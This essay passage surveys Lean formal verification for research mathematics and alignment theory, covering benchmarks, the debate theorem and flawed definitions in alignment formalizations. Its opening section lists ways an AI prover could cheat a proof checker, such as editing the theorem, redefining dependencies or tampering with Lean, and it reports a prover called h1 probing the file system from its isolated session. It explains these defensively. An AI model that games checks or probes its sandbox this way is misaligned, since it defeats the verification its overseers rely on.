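Compiling without `sorry` is not enough when the prover can edit the file, since it could also have edited the theorem. Two tools, SafeVerify and Comparator, guard against this by comparing the submission with a trusted copy of the statement. Comparator comes from the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, and Adamczewski and Bloom list the main ways to cheat and how the tools, together with isolated machines, block them:

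| Way to cheat | Defence |
|---|---|
| Prove a theorem that only resembles the target | The statement must be identical to the trusted copy |
| Redefine something that the statement depends on | Those definitions must be identical too |
| Assume the result as an axiom, or leave a `sorry` | Only Lean's three standard axioms may appear |
| Insert a theorem without a kernel check | The kernel rechecks the whole submission from scratch |
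| Use `native_decide`, which trusts Lean's compiler instead of the kernel | The command adds a further axiom, so the check fails |
| Tamper with Lean or Mathlib on the prover's machine | Only the text of the proof leaves that machine, and a clean copy of Lean compiles it |

*A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that a prover called h1 tried to look through the file system from its Lean session, and that its prompt now explains that the session is isolated, to discourage this.

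SafeVerify and Comparator do not always agree. Adamczewski checked Claude Opus 4.8's proofs with SafeVerify, which accepted 147, and then ran Comparator on the same submissions. Comparator rejected the proofs of five conjectures whose Lean files had an unusual defect and accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of resources, so it accepted 144 in total. Both tools rely on Lean's kernel, and Firsching and colleagues mention an exploitable kernel bug that has since been fixed.

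An alignment theorem gives a prover more to tamper with, because so much of its meaning is in new definitions. If a submission redefined `Exploits` as a proposition that is always false, any computable prices would count as a logical inductor. The tools would reject that submission. But SafeVerify lets a prover fill in a definition that the trusted file leaves as `sorry`, since some problems need this. Suppose that an author postpones the machine model and writes

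```lean
-- Illustration in Lean-like notation; do not do this
def PolyTime : Set Trader := sorry
```

An author can postpone proofs but must finish every definition before giving the file to a prover. If `PolyTime` is left undefined, the prover could define it as the empty set. No trader would then be left to exploit the market, so pricing every sentence at zero would be enough to prove the existence theorem, and SafeVerify would not reject the proof.

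### Questions that ask for a value

Some problems do require the prover to fill in a definition. In Formal Conjectures, the question "what is the smallest *n* with property P?" has one placeholder for the number and one for the proof:

```lean
def smallest_n.answer : ℕ := sorry

@[question value]
theorem smallest_n : IsLeast {n : ℕ | P n} smallest_n.answer := by
  sorry
```

Firsching and colleagues point out that if a theorem contains a bare placeholder for the answer, filling it in could change what the theorem states. In the Lean statement `1 / 2 * 2 = sorry`, for example, the kind of number isn't fixed until the placeholder is replaced. The answer is 1 for rational numbers but 0 for natural numbers, because natural-number division rounds 1/2 down to 0. Putting the answer in a separate definition fixes the kind of number beforehand.

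The value can also be more complicated than a number. Tsoukalas and colleagues gave AlphaProof Nexus a theorem about the convergence rate of an optimization method for two-player games, and let it change the method's step-size schedule. It found a new schedule along with a proof of a better rate. Many results in learning theory have this form, and someone who wanted a regret bound for an infra-Bayesian agent could likewise leave the learning rate or the bound itself open.

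### Winning on the wrong statement

None of these safeguards protects against a statement that was wrong from the start. Adamczewski (2026) announced his results to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) mailing list in a thread titled *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, and within hours readers found two false successes. The formal statement for sequence A379240 mixed up two other sequences, so the disproof did not apply to the real conjecture. Another conjecture was that a certain sequence is defined for every positive *n*, but the Lean version covered every natural number, and the "disproof" used *n* = 0.

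Tsoukalas and colleagues created these statements with an AI system and required their own prover to verify the first few terms of each sequence before attempting a conjecture. That test checks the definition of the sequence but not the range of *n* in the conjecture. Each of the two false successes cost about a dollar or less, and Adamczewski recommends scepticism about any conjecture that a model resolves for under five dollars. The five-dollar threshold is only a rough impression from one dataset, but an unexpectedly cheap solution to any conjecture is a good reason to recheck its statement.

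A correct formal statement can still differ from the question its author had in mind. AlphaProof Nexus solved a version of a problem on Ben Green's list in which certain functions take real values. Green then explained that he had meant complex values. Numerical calculations suggested a counterexample to the complex version, the team formalized the claim that the counterexample was valid, and the system proved it. Someone who formalizes an alignment conjecture can often check the intended meaning with the person who posed it, since most of these people still work on their conjectures and can answer an email.

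### Success rates

The most varied test uses the same 100 statements as the audit of Formal Conjectures, none of them tagged as open. Firsching and colleagues tested models that wrote one proof without tools, models that could use Lean and revise their work, and specialized systems that searched for a proof. Without tools, scores ranged from 22.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 38.6 percent for Claude Opus 5. With tools, Opus 5 reached 68 percent and the much weaker GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 26.5 to 62 percent. Access to Lean's error messages therefore mattered more than the choice among these models. AlphaProof alone rose from 43.1 to 48.7 percent with 16 times as much search.

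These figures are limited evidence of how well the models can prove research mathematics. Half of the 100 statements are research problems, and the rest are tests, basic facts and textbook results. Opus 5 proved 68 statements, so it proved between 18 and 50 of the research problems. All of the research problems had known solutions, which may have been in the models' training data.

On a matching set of 100 open problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and AlphaProof Nexus solved none in the first runs, which had modest budgets. The maintainers have since reclassified 17 of the problems as solved. Thirteen of these have a formal proof, one follows from a related conjecture that someone settled, and three turned out to have been solved in the literature already.

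Larger runs on open problems have produced the following results. The Erdős problems in the last row are a selection of 68 conjectures that Bloom considered especially interesting and difficult.

| Statements | Date | System and limit per problem | Settled | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 353 Erdős statements | May 2026 | AlphaProof Nexus, 3,000 rounds | 9 (3%) | Tsoukalas and colleagues |
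| 492 OEIS conjectures | May 2026 | AlphaProof Nexus | 44 (9%) | Tsoukalas and colleagues |
| The same 492 | August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, $50 | 147 (30%) | Adamczewski |
| 100 of the 492 | August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, $200 | 44 (44%) | Adamczewski |
| 68 hard Erdős conjectures | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, $300 | 2 (3%) | Adamczewski and Bloom |

According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine Erdős statements belong to seven problems, and AlphaProof Nexus settled four of those problems without any doubt. Whether it settled a fifth depends on how "density" is read. Another problem had three parts, of which the system settled two, and for the last problem it proved only a variant.

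The OEIS results, which rose from 44 to 147, are also not directly comparable. A person reviewed all 44 earlier results and found the statements correct, but nobody reviewed the 147, which include false successes like those people on the mailing list found. The 147 also came from models that were two to three months newer. Even so, more than a hundred of the 147 statements would have to be bad to erase the gain, so most of the improvement is probably real.

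Adamczewski's system was much simpler than AlphaProof Nexus. It gave the model a command line, a text editor and a tool that reported its remaining budget. Neither a library of 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more elaborate agent improved the model's score. Tsoukalas and colleagues had already found that their basic loop could solve all nine Erdős statements, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones. Someone with an alignment conjecture in Lean can therefore make a serious attempt at it with a general-purpose model and ordinary tools.

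The result on the 68 hard Erdős conjectures was soon out of date. Further attempts with larger budgets brought GPT-6 Astra's total to five, while four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, counted 17 of the 68 as solved, with or without AI. OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month accounted for many of them.

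### Unfinished lemmas in working projects

Most of these benchmarks use definitions that Mathlib contains or nearly contains. A prover working on an alignment project would have to use definitions that exist only in that project. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. It collects placeholders from 78 active Lean projects, including the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, for provers to fill. A placeholder can stand for a whole theorem or for one step within a proof. The January 2026 snapshot contains 5,663 placeholders.

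Letson and colleagues tested 1,000 of the most recent ones:

| Prover | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.0% | 20.5% |
| Lean's standard proof commands | 8.4% | not applicable |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.8% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 13.2% |
| Kimina Prover 8B, a specialized prover | 1.8% | 7.7% |

In a single attempt, Lean's built-in commands did better than two of the three large general models. The specialized prover, trained largely for competition problems, did worst. A system that could use Lean's error messages to try again did best, but it still missed some goals that simpler methods solved. An author should therefore run the built-in commands on every placeholder before paying for anything else.

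The percentages describe models from late 2025 and are surely too low for those of late 2026. The 1,000 tasks also mix course exercises and software tools with 562 placeholders from projects that formalize mathematics. Provers do worse when a goal depends on unfamiliar local definitions, because the model cannot have learned the useful lemmas about them in training, and this pattern should last longer than the percentages.

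### Statements that existed before the proof

Three major announcements in 2026 showed another use for a collection of statements. The Jacobian conjecture is that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions, which he said he had found with Claude Fable 5. The Hopf problem is whether the six-dimensional sphere can carry a complex structure, meaning local complex coordinates that fit together properly. Alpöge announced that it can. OpenAI then announced that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) dates that announcement to 8 September.

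The Formal Conjectures repository already contained statements of the Jacobian, Hopf and Navier–Stokes problems. Firsching and colleagues report that a formal proof of the Jacobian counterexample is now in the repository, and that Boris Alexeev has published one for the Hopf problem elsewhere. OpenAI's formalization uses the repository's statement of the Navier–Stokes problem and changes only its imports, labels, namespace and notation.

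In each case, the people who wrote the statement did not know what the proof would look like, so they could not have chosen a definition to make the proof easier, added a hypothesis it needed or weakened the conclusion to what someone had managed to show. Readers can check this against the earlier version in the repository's history. When the same team writes the statement and the proof together, readers have to rule out these possibilities by studying the definitions.

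Lean's protection mattered least for the Jacobian counterexample, an explicit polynomial map that is easy to check with ordinary algebra software. The other two results have long proofs that few people could check by hand, and their statements involve much more machinery.

The kernel verified that each formal statement has a proof, but not that the statement is faithful. An early date does not guarantee faithfulness either, since contributors have found many errors in other entries. The kernel's check also does not determine which version of a problem mathematicians regard as the real one. The official description of the Navier–Stokes problem offers four alternatives, any of which would settle it, and OpenAI's result covers the two that allow an external force. The question without such a force, which some people may care about most, remains open.

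For mathematicians, accepting a proof also involves understanding it. Adamczewski and Bloom are confident in the formal proofs of the five Erdős conjectures that GPT-6 Astra settled, but they say people have not yet properly "digested" them. They call their own explanations placeholders until experts write full papers. Understanding also matters in alignment theory, where people want a theorem partly for the insight its proof gives into how agents behave.

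### Alignment conjectures as targets

The sources that Firsching and colleagues list for their statements include Erdős's problems, the OEIS, Wikipedia, Green's list, open quantum problems and a notebook of problems in group theory, but no research agenda in alignment. A collection of alignment conjectures may exist elsewhere, perhaps in a small repository, but it would not get the regular attempts from several provers that problems in Formal Conjectures receive. An author could get those attempts for free by submitting a conjecture to Formal Conjectures.

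A theorem already proved on paper could also be proposed as a problem for Lean's leaderboard for AI formalization. The leaderboard accepts new problems for review, prefers ones with a publicly available informal solution, and checks submissions with Comparator. The statement should need at most about a page of definitions beyond Mathlib. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would easily meet this limit, but logical induction with polynomial-time traders would not.

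Provers succeed most often in fields unlike most alignment theory. Tsoukalas and colleagues report successes mainly in combinatorics, convex optimization and number theory, where Mathlib is mature and problems can often be split into manageable parts. They add that most Erdős problems remained out of reach, and problems that need extensive new theory even more so. Adamczewski chose conjectures about integer sequences partly because they do not rest on long chains of definitions, but a theorem about logical inductors does rest on such a chain.

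Neglect may also help provers, because a conjecture that few people have tried may be much easier than its open status suggests. Many of the OEIS conjectures had probably received little attention before AI systems tried them. For 47 percent of them, the database entry for the underlying sequence lists no links or references. Conjectures in alignment theory also tend to have had few attempts. Provers should do best on those that concern finite objects and need only a few new definitions, and there is now an example of this kind.

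### Kosoy's question about zipline programs

Vanessa Kosoy, one of the originators of infra-Bayesianism, has also worked on algorithms that predict the next letter of a sequence. She wants them to run efficiently and make few mistakes whenever the sequence has a short description of a certain type. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, November 2026) answers one of her questions, which compares two types of description.

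A *zipline program* builds a word by interleaving smaller words, taking one letter from each in turn. Interleaving "ab" with itself gives "aabb", and interleaving that with itself gives "aaaabbbb". Each step can reuse earlier results, so *k* steps can produce a word of 2^*k* letters. The size of a program is the total number of inputs to its steps, which is 6 for "aaaabbbb". The *zipline complexity* ZLC(*x*) is the size of the smallest program whose output begins with the word *x*.

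An *arithmetic repetition system* describes a word by stating some letters and copying the rest from earlier positions. Each copying rule copies letters from evenly spaced positions to other evenly spaced positions. In "abacadae", for example, one can state the first "a" and use one rule to copy each letter in an odd-numbered position two places further on. Four more statements give the letters b, c, d and e, for a total size of 6. ARC(*x*) is the size of the smallest such system for the word *x*.

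Kosoy had a polynomial-time predictor whose number of mistakes on a word *x* of length *n* is at most about ARC(*x*) log *n*. She wanted a similar guarantee in terms of ZLC(*x*), which would follow if ARC(*x*) were always at most ZLC(*x*) times a power of log *n*. She proved that ARC(*x*) is at most ZLC(*x*) times a constant multiple of *n*^(1/3), and asked whether that factor is tight.

Mayer proved that it is not. For every word of length *n*,

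ARC(*x*) ≤ 2*n*^(1/4) · ZLC(*x*),

and for every exponent below 1/4 and every large enough *n*, some word of two letters has a ratio ARC(*x*)/ZLC(*x*) of at least *n* to that exponent. The best possible exponent is therefore exactly 1/4. For a word of 10¹² letters, and ignoring constants, the factor falls from 10,000 to 1,000. The lower bound is less welcome, because it shows that no power of log *n* is enough. Kosoy's predictor for ARC does not give the guarantee she wanted by this route, and whether another efficient predictor does remains open.

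Both halves of the proof rest on a short calculation. A program can use the same part many times, and each use spreads that part's letters along positions *st* + *i*, where *t* = 0, 1, 2, … counts the letters, *s* is the spacing and *i*, which is below *s*, is the starting point. A letter can be copied only from an earlier position, so the difficult letters are those in the use that comes earliest. Suppose that a use with a wider spacing *s* comes before one with a narrower spacing *r* and starting point *j*, at the same letter *t*. Then

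*st* + *i* < *rt* + *j*, so (*s* − *r*)*t* < *j* < *r*.

Multiplying by *t* gives (*s* − *r*)*t*² ≤ *rt* ≤ *st* + *i* < *n*, so *t* is below √*n*, and the wider use can be earliest only near the start of the part. Kosoy's bound comes from accounting for each stretch of difficult letters separately. Mayer reduces the total by handling the most crowded letters near the start one at a time. For the lower bound, he builds programs in which the earliest use keeps changing among many uses, and fills those stretches with random letters, which no single copying rule can reproduce in bulk.

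According to Mayer, AI agents built on Claude and GPT-6 Astra found the constructions and proofs, drafted the paper, wrote the Lean code and reviewed one another's work. Mayer designed the workflow, chose the questions and results, commented on drafts, reviewed the proofs and checked the main definitions and statements in Lean. The Lean code covers every numbered definition, statement and proof step of the paper's own argument, using only the standard axioms. A few side comparisons with other measures rely on published results and are either formalized as conditional theorems or not formalized.

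Kosoy had posed her question in ordinary mathematical prose, and the agents apparently had no earlier formal version to start from. This weakens one argument for writing formal statements in advance, which is that a prover needs a formal target. By late 2026, AI agents directed by an expert could start from an informal question and produce the definitions, the statement and the proof.

A formal version would also have been harder to write well than it looks. If it had asked only whether the factor *n*^(1/3) is tight, a prover could have answered no with an exponent of 0.33, which says almost nothing about prediction. It would have been better to ask for the exponent itself:

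```lean
-- Illustration in Lean-like notation
def zipExponent.answer : ℝ := sorry

theorem zipExponent :
    IsGLB {c : ℝ | ∃ C, ∀ x : List Bool, x ≠ [] →
      ARC x ≤ C * x.length ^ c * ZLC x} zipExponent.answer := by
  sorry
```

With `IsGLB`, the answer is the greatest lower bound of the exponents that work. `IsLeast`, the more natural choice, also requires the answer to be one of those exponents. If the true factor had been *n*^(1/4) log *n*, every exponent above 1/4 would have worked but 1/4 would not, so there would have been no least exponent and the `IsLeast` version would have had no correct answer. Mayer's bound has no logarithm, so both versions are true with the answer 1/4, but nobody could have known that beforehand. Someone would also have had to check the answer, because a prover could simply have filled in "the greatest lower bound of the set of exponents that work".

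The argument from independence still holds, and may matter more as provers do more of the work. In Mayer's project, the agents that wrote the proofs also wrote the definitions, so his check was the main protection against a wrong definition that made the proofs easier. Suppose the agents had defined interleaving with Lean's standard `zip` function, which pairs up two lists and drops whatever is left of the longer one. Interleaving "abc" with "xy" would then lose the final "c", whereas Kosoy's version stops at the first missing letter and gives "axbyc". The kernel would not catch the mistake, because it would accept a proof about either version.

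The check was manageable here because the definitions take up only about a page and Mayer's paper gives the number of Kosoy's corresponding definition beside each one. It would take far longer for logical induction, which depends on a much longer chain of definitions. If Kosoy had written the two definitions in Lean when she posed the question, even without a theorem, Mayer's agents could have used them, and readers would not have to check whether ARC and ZLC meant what she intended.

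One success is also weak evidence of how often this approach works. Mayer chose a question and reported the answer, and nobody knows how many similar questions people have given to such agents without result. Adamczewski and Bloom raise the same objection to most announcements of AI mathematics. Researchers could measure the success rate by creating a public list of formal alignment conjectures and running every new prover on it under the same budget.

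## What a complete proof adds and what it leaves unchecked

Once a person or a prover has filled the last placeholder, the statement is certain to follow from Lean's axioms, however long the proof is. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and gave Claude most of the credit. Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that the Lean code has 17 million lines, and that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative declared full confidence in the result a day later. Nobody can read that much code in a day, but people can read Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which takes only a few lines.

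Test lemmas, witnesses and reviews make a statement more credible, but only a proof rules out that it is false. Writing the proof also exposes missing hypotheses. If the author forgot the consistency assumption in the convergence theorem, for example, they would get stuck at a goal that requires a plausible world, because no hypothesis provides one. A proof can also reveal surplus hypotheses, because Lean warns about any hypothesis in the statement that the proof never uses.

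Later theorems can use a finished proof as a lemma without depending on a placeholder. If `#print axioms` lists only Lean's three standard axioms, any other assumption must be in the theorem's statement or in the definitions under it, and someone still has to check those.

### Existence and the other theorems about logical inductors

The existence theorem for logical inductors does something that no theorem about their properties can do. The two kinds of theorem have different forms:

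```lean
-- Illustration in Lean-like notation
existence : ∃ P, LogicalInductor P
property  : ∀ P, LogicalInductor P → Q P
```

A proof of existence rules out a definition that no prices satisfy, such as the one without the lower bound. Proofs of fifty properties would not reveal this problem. The existence proof also makes those properties informative, because they then describe at least one sequence of prices.

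The construction by Garrabrant and colleagues uses nearly every clause of the definition, so a wrong clause tends to break a particular step:

| Clause | Where the existence proof uses it |
|---|---|
| Orders depend continuously on prices | A fixed-point theorem finds prices at which the combined "trading firm" gains almost nothing |
| One program can list the traders | The firm can include all of them, with shrinking weights |
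| An exploiting trader's losses have a limit | A large enough budget never restricts that trader, so its budgeted copy still exploits the market |
| The deductive process is computable | The algorithm can work out which worlds are plausible each day |

Without the lower bound, a trader's losses may be unlimited, in which case no budget is large enough. The author would get stuck at the budgeting step and could trace the problem to the missing clause.

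An existence proof shows that a definition can be satisfied, but not that it is demanding enough. If a criterion is too loose, even a market that treats every atom as a fair coin meets it. Also proving that the definition implies a demanding property, such as provability induction, rules out a criterion that loose.

An existence proof in Lean also need not contain an algorithm. Take the claim that some program prints 1 if a certain open conjecture is true and 0 if it is false. This follows immediately from Lean's standard axioms, because either the program that always prints 1 or the one that always prints 0 will do, but the proof does not identify which one. In principle, a proof that a computable logical inductor exists could also leave the algorithm unidentified. An author who wants the algorithm in the file should define it as a function and prove that its output is a logical inductor.

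### The debate theorem

One theorem about debate has had a complete Lean proof since 2023. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) consider a long computation that uses human judgement at some steps. People cannot check every step, so two AI systems, here called Alice and Bob, argue about the result before a verifier who can consult people only a limited number of times.

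One of the paper's examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, and whether a study has such a flaw is a matter of judgement. Human judgement is therefore an *oracle* in this model, a black box that answers yes or no with some probability. Alice claims that the whole computation outputs "yes" with probability at least 2/3. The debate then goes through the computation one bit at a time:

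1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1.
2. Bob accepts her figure or objects to it.
3. If he accepts, a random draw with that probability sets the bit and the debate continues.
4. If he objects, the debate stops. The verifier samples human judgements on that one step, and Alice wins if her figure is close enough to the result.
5. If Bob never objects, the last bit is the answer.

Suppose Alice says there is a 3/4 chance that a person will call a study flawed. If Bob objects, the verifier asks human raters only about that study. Alice wins if about three quarters of them call it flawed.

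Alice could try to cheat by making errors too small for the verifier to detect. Whether these errors matter depends on the computation. If it needs 1,000 "yes" answers in a row, lowering the probability of each from 1 to 0.999 lowers the probability of success from 1 to about 0.37. If it instead returns one of the 1,000 answers at random, the same change lowers the probability of success by only 0.001. The theorem therefore assumes that the computation is *K-Lipschitz*, meaning that a change of at most δ in the oracle's probabilities changes the output probability by at most *K*δ.

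Under this assumption, honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 when her claim is true, however Bob plays. If the correct answer is "no", honest Bob keeps the probability of a "yes" verdict to at most 2/5, however Alice plays. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap. The number of human judgements is proportional to *K*² and does not grow with the length of the computation. But with the constants printed in the paper and *K* = 1, the verifier still takes about 20 million samples to settle one objection.

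*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean repository for this theorem, lists its main files by role:

| File | Contents | Needed to understand the result? |
|---|---|---|
| `Prob/Defs.lean` | Probability distributions | Yes |
| `Comp/Defs.lean` | Random computations that can query oracles | Yes |
| `Comp/Oracle.lean` | The model of the computation and the Lipschitz condition | Yes |
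| `Debate/Protocol.lean` | The protocol, the honest players and the meaning of "correct" | Yes |
| `Debate/Correct.lean` | The final correctness theorems | Yes |
| `Debate/Cost.lean` | The number of queries each player makes | For the cost results |
| `Debate/Details.lean` | Details of the proof | No |

A reader who trusts the kernel can skip the proofs in all seven files, but has to read definitions in at least five of them. The central one is short. Simplified, one round of the protocol looks like this:

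```lean
-- Simplified illustration of one round
def round (alice bob verifier) (bits) := do
  let p ← alice bits
  if ← bob bits p then
    let b ← biasedCoin p
    return .continue (b :: bits)
  else
    return .stop (← verifier bits p)
```

*Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) explained two of the repository's design choices to the Lean users' forum. First, a computation can access the oracle only through explicit queries. This makes the query counts trustworthy, because a programmer cannot use an answer without counting the query, whereas CSLib's `TimeM` allows this. Second, each participant has a separately labelled oracle, so Alice's, Bob's and the verifier's queries have separate counts.

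The other choice was to allow only distributions with finitely many outcomes. Mathlib's general type for discrete distributions also covers infinitely many outcomes, where expected values can fail to exist. For example, if a payoff is 2^*n* with probability 1/2^*n* for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each term adds 1 to the expected value and the sum is infinite. Lean assigns such a sum the value 0 by convention, so even the rule that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations needs extra hypotheses, which are unnecessary when there are finitely many outcomes. Irving was not fully sure of this decision, but when he compared the two approaches, he found the extra conditions annoying enough to justify it.

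The formal theorem differs from the theorem on paper in several ways:

| | Paper | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Counts the steps of both players and the verifier | Counts only oracle queries |
| Memory | Appears in some of the paper's results | Left out |
| Random draws | Alice and Bob each supply a number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds them | A trusted source of randomness |
| Lipschitz condition | One *K* for all inputs | One *K* for the input in question |
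| Constants | As printed | Different |

The change to the Lipschitz condition slightly strengthens the theorem. If the review procedure is stable for caffeine but fragile for some other substance, the paper's definition requires *K* to cover the fragile case even when nobody asks about that substance.

The change to the random draws leaves unchecked a small argument that neither player in the paper's protocol can bias the draw alone. Adding any independent number to a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, then keeping only the fractional part, gives a uniformly random result. The Lean theorem simply starts from a fair draw. The repository's distributions also could not express the paper's version directly, because a uniform number between 0 and 1 has infinitely many possible values.

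The value of a full proof is clearest where the Lean constants differ from the printed ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tell readers who are unsure to trust the Lean constants. A Lean statement with a placeholder for its proof would not justify that trust, because it would compile with any constants.

Even with a full proof, an error in a definition could have gone unnoticed. For example, the formalizer might have written the Lipschitz condition with "less than" instead of "at most" and applied it to every pair of oracles, including an oracle paired with itself. In that case both sides of the inequality would be 0, so the condition would require 0 < 0 and no computation could satisfy it. The proof would still be valid, but the theorem would apply to nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that every computation of *T* steps is *K*-Lipschitz for some *K* proportional to *T*. Trying to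 prove that observation as a test lemma would expose the mistake.

Irving described the theorem as fairly simple, and according to the paper, the main purpose of formalizing it was to learn Lean 4. He also hoped the formalization would provide the basic setting for later debate theorems. The repository supports several oracles, though this theorem essentially needs only one, because future protocols might give the machines heuristics that people lack. This generality is useful only if someone formalizes such a protocol.

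### Games, agreement and learning

For program equilibrium, the finished proofs led directly to a further result. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, listed for ICML 2026, formalizes games between programs that search for proofs about each other's source code. A program might, for example, cooperate if it finds a proof, below some length limit, that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies of this program meet, each searches for a proof about a program that is searching for a proof about it, so the outcome is not obvious.

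The library contains nine programs and 45 outcome theorems, one for each pairing, including each program against itself. People wrote the original proofs by hand, and an AI pipeline later reproved 40 of the 45 on its own. The paper then uses the outcomes to find the Nash equilibria of a game in which each player chooses one of the programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching programs. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but many equilibria of the program game are cooperative.

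Checking an equilibrium requires knowing how each program would have done against the alternatives, so a single wrong outcome could add or remove an equilibrium. With 45 placeholders instead of proofs, the list of equilibria would have been a guess. The proofs do not show whether the nine programs are a good selection. A tenth program could do better against one of them and remove an equilibrium without making any theorem false.

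The formalization of Aumann's agreement theorem shows how hard it can be to tell what was learned from a proof. The theorem concerns two people who start with the same probabilities and then learn different things. If their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on, then those probabilities are equal. Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* contains a Lean proof that was cleaned up by hand. It also contains the input and output of the company's prover for this theorem and for a variant in which people believe things with probability at least *p* instead of knowing them for certain.

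Fortune's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reported that the system had found an assumption Aumann stated but never proved. According to the article, economists whom Scott Kominers of Harvard consulted found the point sensible and thought Aumann knew it. A complete proof of the theorem now exists, so "broken" is too strong a word for the gap.

In the discussion under Aaronson's *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, he asked what the Lean proof had taught anyone, since people have known for half a century that the theorem requires a common prior. A commenter replied that the two people's priors only have to agree on the probability of *E* given *C*, where *E* is the event in question and *C* is the smallest event that is common knowledge.

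This is correct but adds little, as a short calculation shows. One person's information divides *C* into pieces, and that person assigns *E* the same probability *a* on every piece because *a* is common knowledge. Averaging over the pieces gives *a* again, so that person's prior probability of *E* given *C* is *a*. The same reasoning gives *b* for the other person. The weaker assumption therefore amounts to *a* = *b*, which is the theorem's conclusion. A formal proof can show exactly which assumption it uses, but people have to judge whether a weaker assumption is a discovery.

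*Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, a Lean project, formalizes the fundamental theorem of statistical learning (the name does not refer to Lean's kernel). The theorem states that a class of yes-or-no rules can be learned from random examples exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. The project contains 354 theorems in 21,522 lines, with no placeholders for missing proofs. People guided an AI-driven search for the proofs.

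The usual argument considers the event that some rule in the class does much worse on new data than on the sample. If the class has uncountably many rules, this event may not have a well-defined probability. Textbooks often skip the condition that rules this out, but a proof in Lean cannot. According to the project, work on such conditions separated two of them, one based on Borel sets and one on the broader family of analytic sets, and so corrected a 2024 paper by Krapp and Wirth.

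If that is right, completing the proof uncovered an error in published work, not just an omission in a formal statement. The claim comes from the project itself, though. The kernel can confirm that the two conditions differ as the Lean file defines them, but someone still has to check that Krapp and Wirth's paper says otherwise.

### An axiom that rules out every preference

The von Neumann–Morgenstern formalization in *From Axioms to Algorithms* shows how a complete proof can support much less than its name suggests. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which assign a probability to each of finitely many outcomes. The continuity axiom, as printed in both prose and Lean, applies when lottery *p* is at least as good as *q*, *q* is at least as good as *r*, and *p* is strictly better than *r*. It requires one mixture of *p* and *r* to be strictly better than *q* and another to be strictly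 worse, where each mixture gives both *p* and *r* positive weight.

The trouble is that *q* may be the same lottery as *p*. Suppose that someone prefers a car to a bicycle, and let *p* and *q* both be the car and *r* the bicycle. The axiom then requires some gamble between the car and the bicycle to be strictly better than the car itself. But the independence axiom implies the opposite, and the paper proves this as one of its first results:

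- Continuity, with *q* = *p*: some mixture of *p* and *r* is strictly better than *p*.
- Independence: *p* is strictly better than every such mixture.

These contradict each other, so nobody who satisfies the printed axioms can strictly prefer one lottery to another, which leaves only indifference among all lotteries. The existence theorem is then true but trivial, because a utility function that gives every outcome the same value represents that indifference. The uniqueness theorem is equally trivial.

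The usual axiom requires *p* to be strictly better than *q* and *q* strictly better than *r*. Correcting the Lean version means changing two symbols and handling ties between *q* and the other lotteries separately in the proof. The paper's numerical example assumes both strict preferences, which makes the printed axiom look reasonable.

Two of the standard checks would have missed this error. Total indifference satisfies the axioms, so a prover could not derive a contradiction from them, and a search for a preference that satisfies them would have succeeded. To catch it, an author would have had to look for a preference that ranks at least two outcomes differently. The paper states that utility-based preferences satisfy all the axioms when tested, but the listing proves only independence. An attempt to prove continuity for any non-constant utility function would have failed.

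The paper goes on to present Lean definitions as foundations for AI alignment. Its structure for an AI with aligned preferences contains two conditions that amount to the following:

```lean
-- Adapted and simplified; weakly p q means "p is at least as good as q"
deference : ∀ p q,
  (∀ r, human p r → human q r) → weakly p q
safety : ∀ p x,
  catastrophe x → 0 < p x → ∃ q, weakly q p
```

According to the paper, `deference` makes the AI respect clear human preferences. The explanation in the appendix has *p* and *q* the right way round, but the Lean code reverses them. Suppose people consistently prefer a medicine to a placebo, and let *p* be the placebo and *q* the medicine. If people like something less than the placebo, they also like it less than the medicine, so the condition in brackets holds. The code then requires the AI to rank the placebo at least as high as the medicine.

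The condition `safety` has no effect. For any lottery *p* with some chance of a catastrophe, it requires that some lottery be at least as good as *p*. That lottery can be *p* itself, so even an AI that values catastrophe above everything else meets the condition. Requiring a strictly better lottery would be an improvement, but the condition would still be weak, because the AI could rank a catastrophe second out of a hundred outcomes as long as none was among its favourites.

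The main text claims to prove that a reward model has complete and transitive preferences if it fits a non-empty dataset without direct contradictions, but the listing states this as an axiom, and the appendix acknowledges that it has no proof. The claim is also false, because Lean lets a user replace the reward model's default preference relation, which compares expected utilities. If the dataset contains only the comparison *p* over *q*, a relation that holds for that pair and no other fits the data but is not complete, since it does not rank *p* as at least as good as itself.

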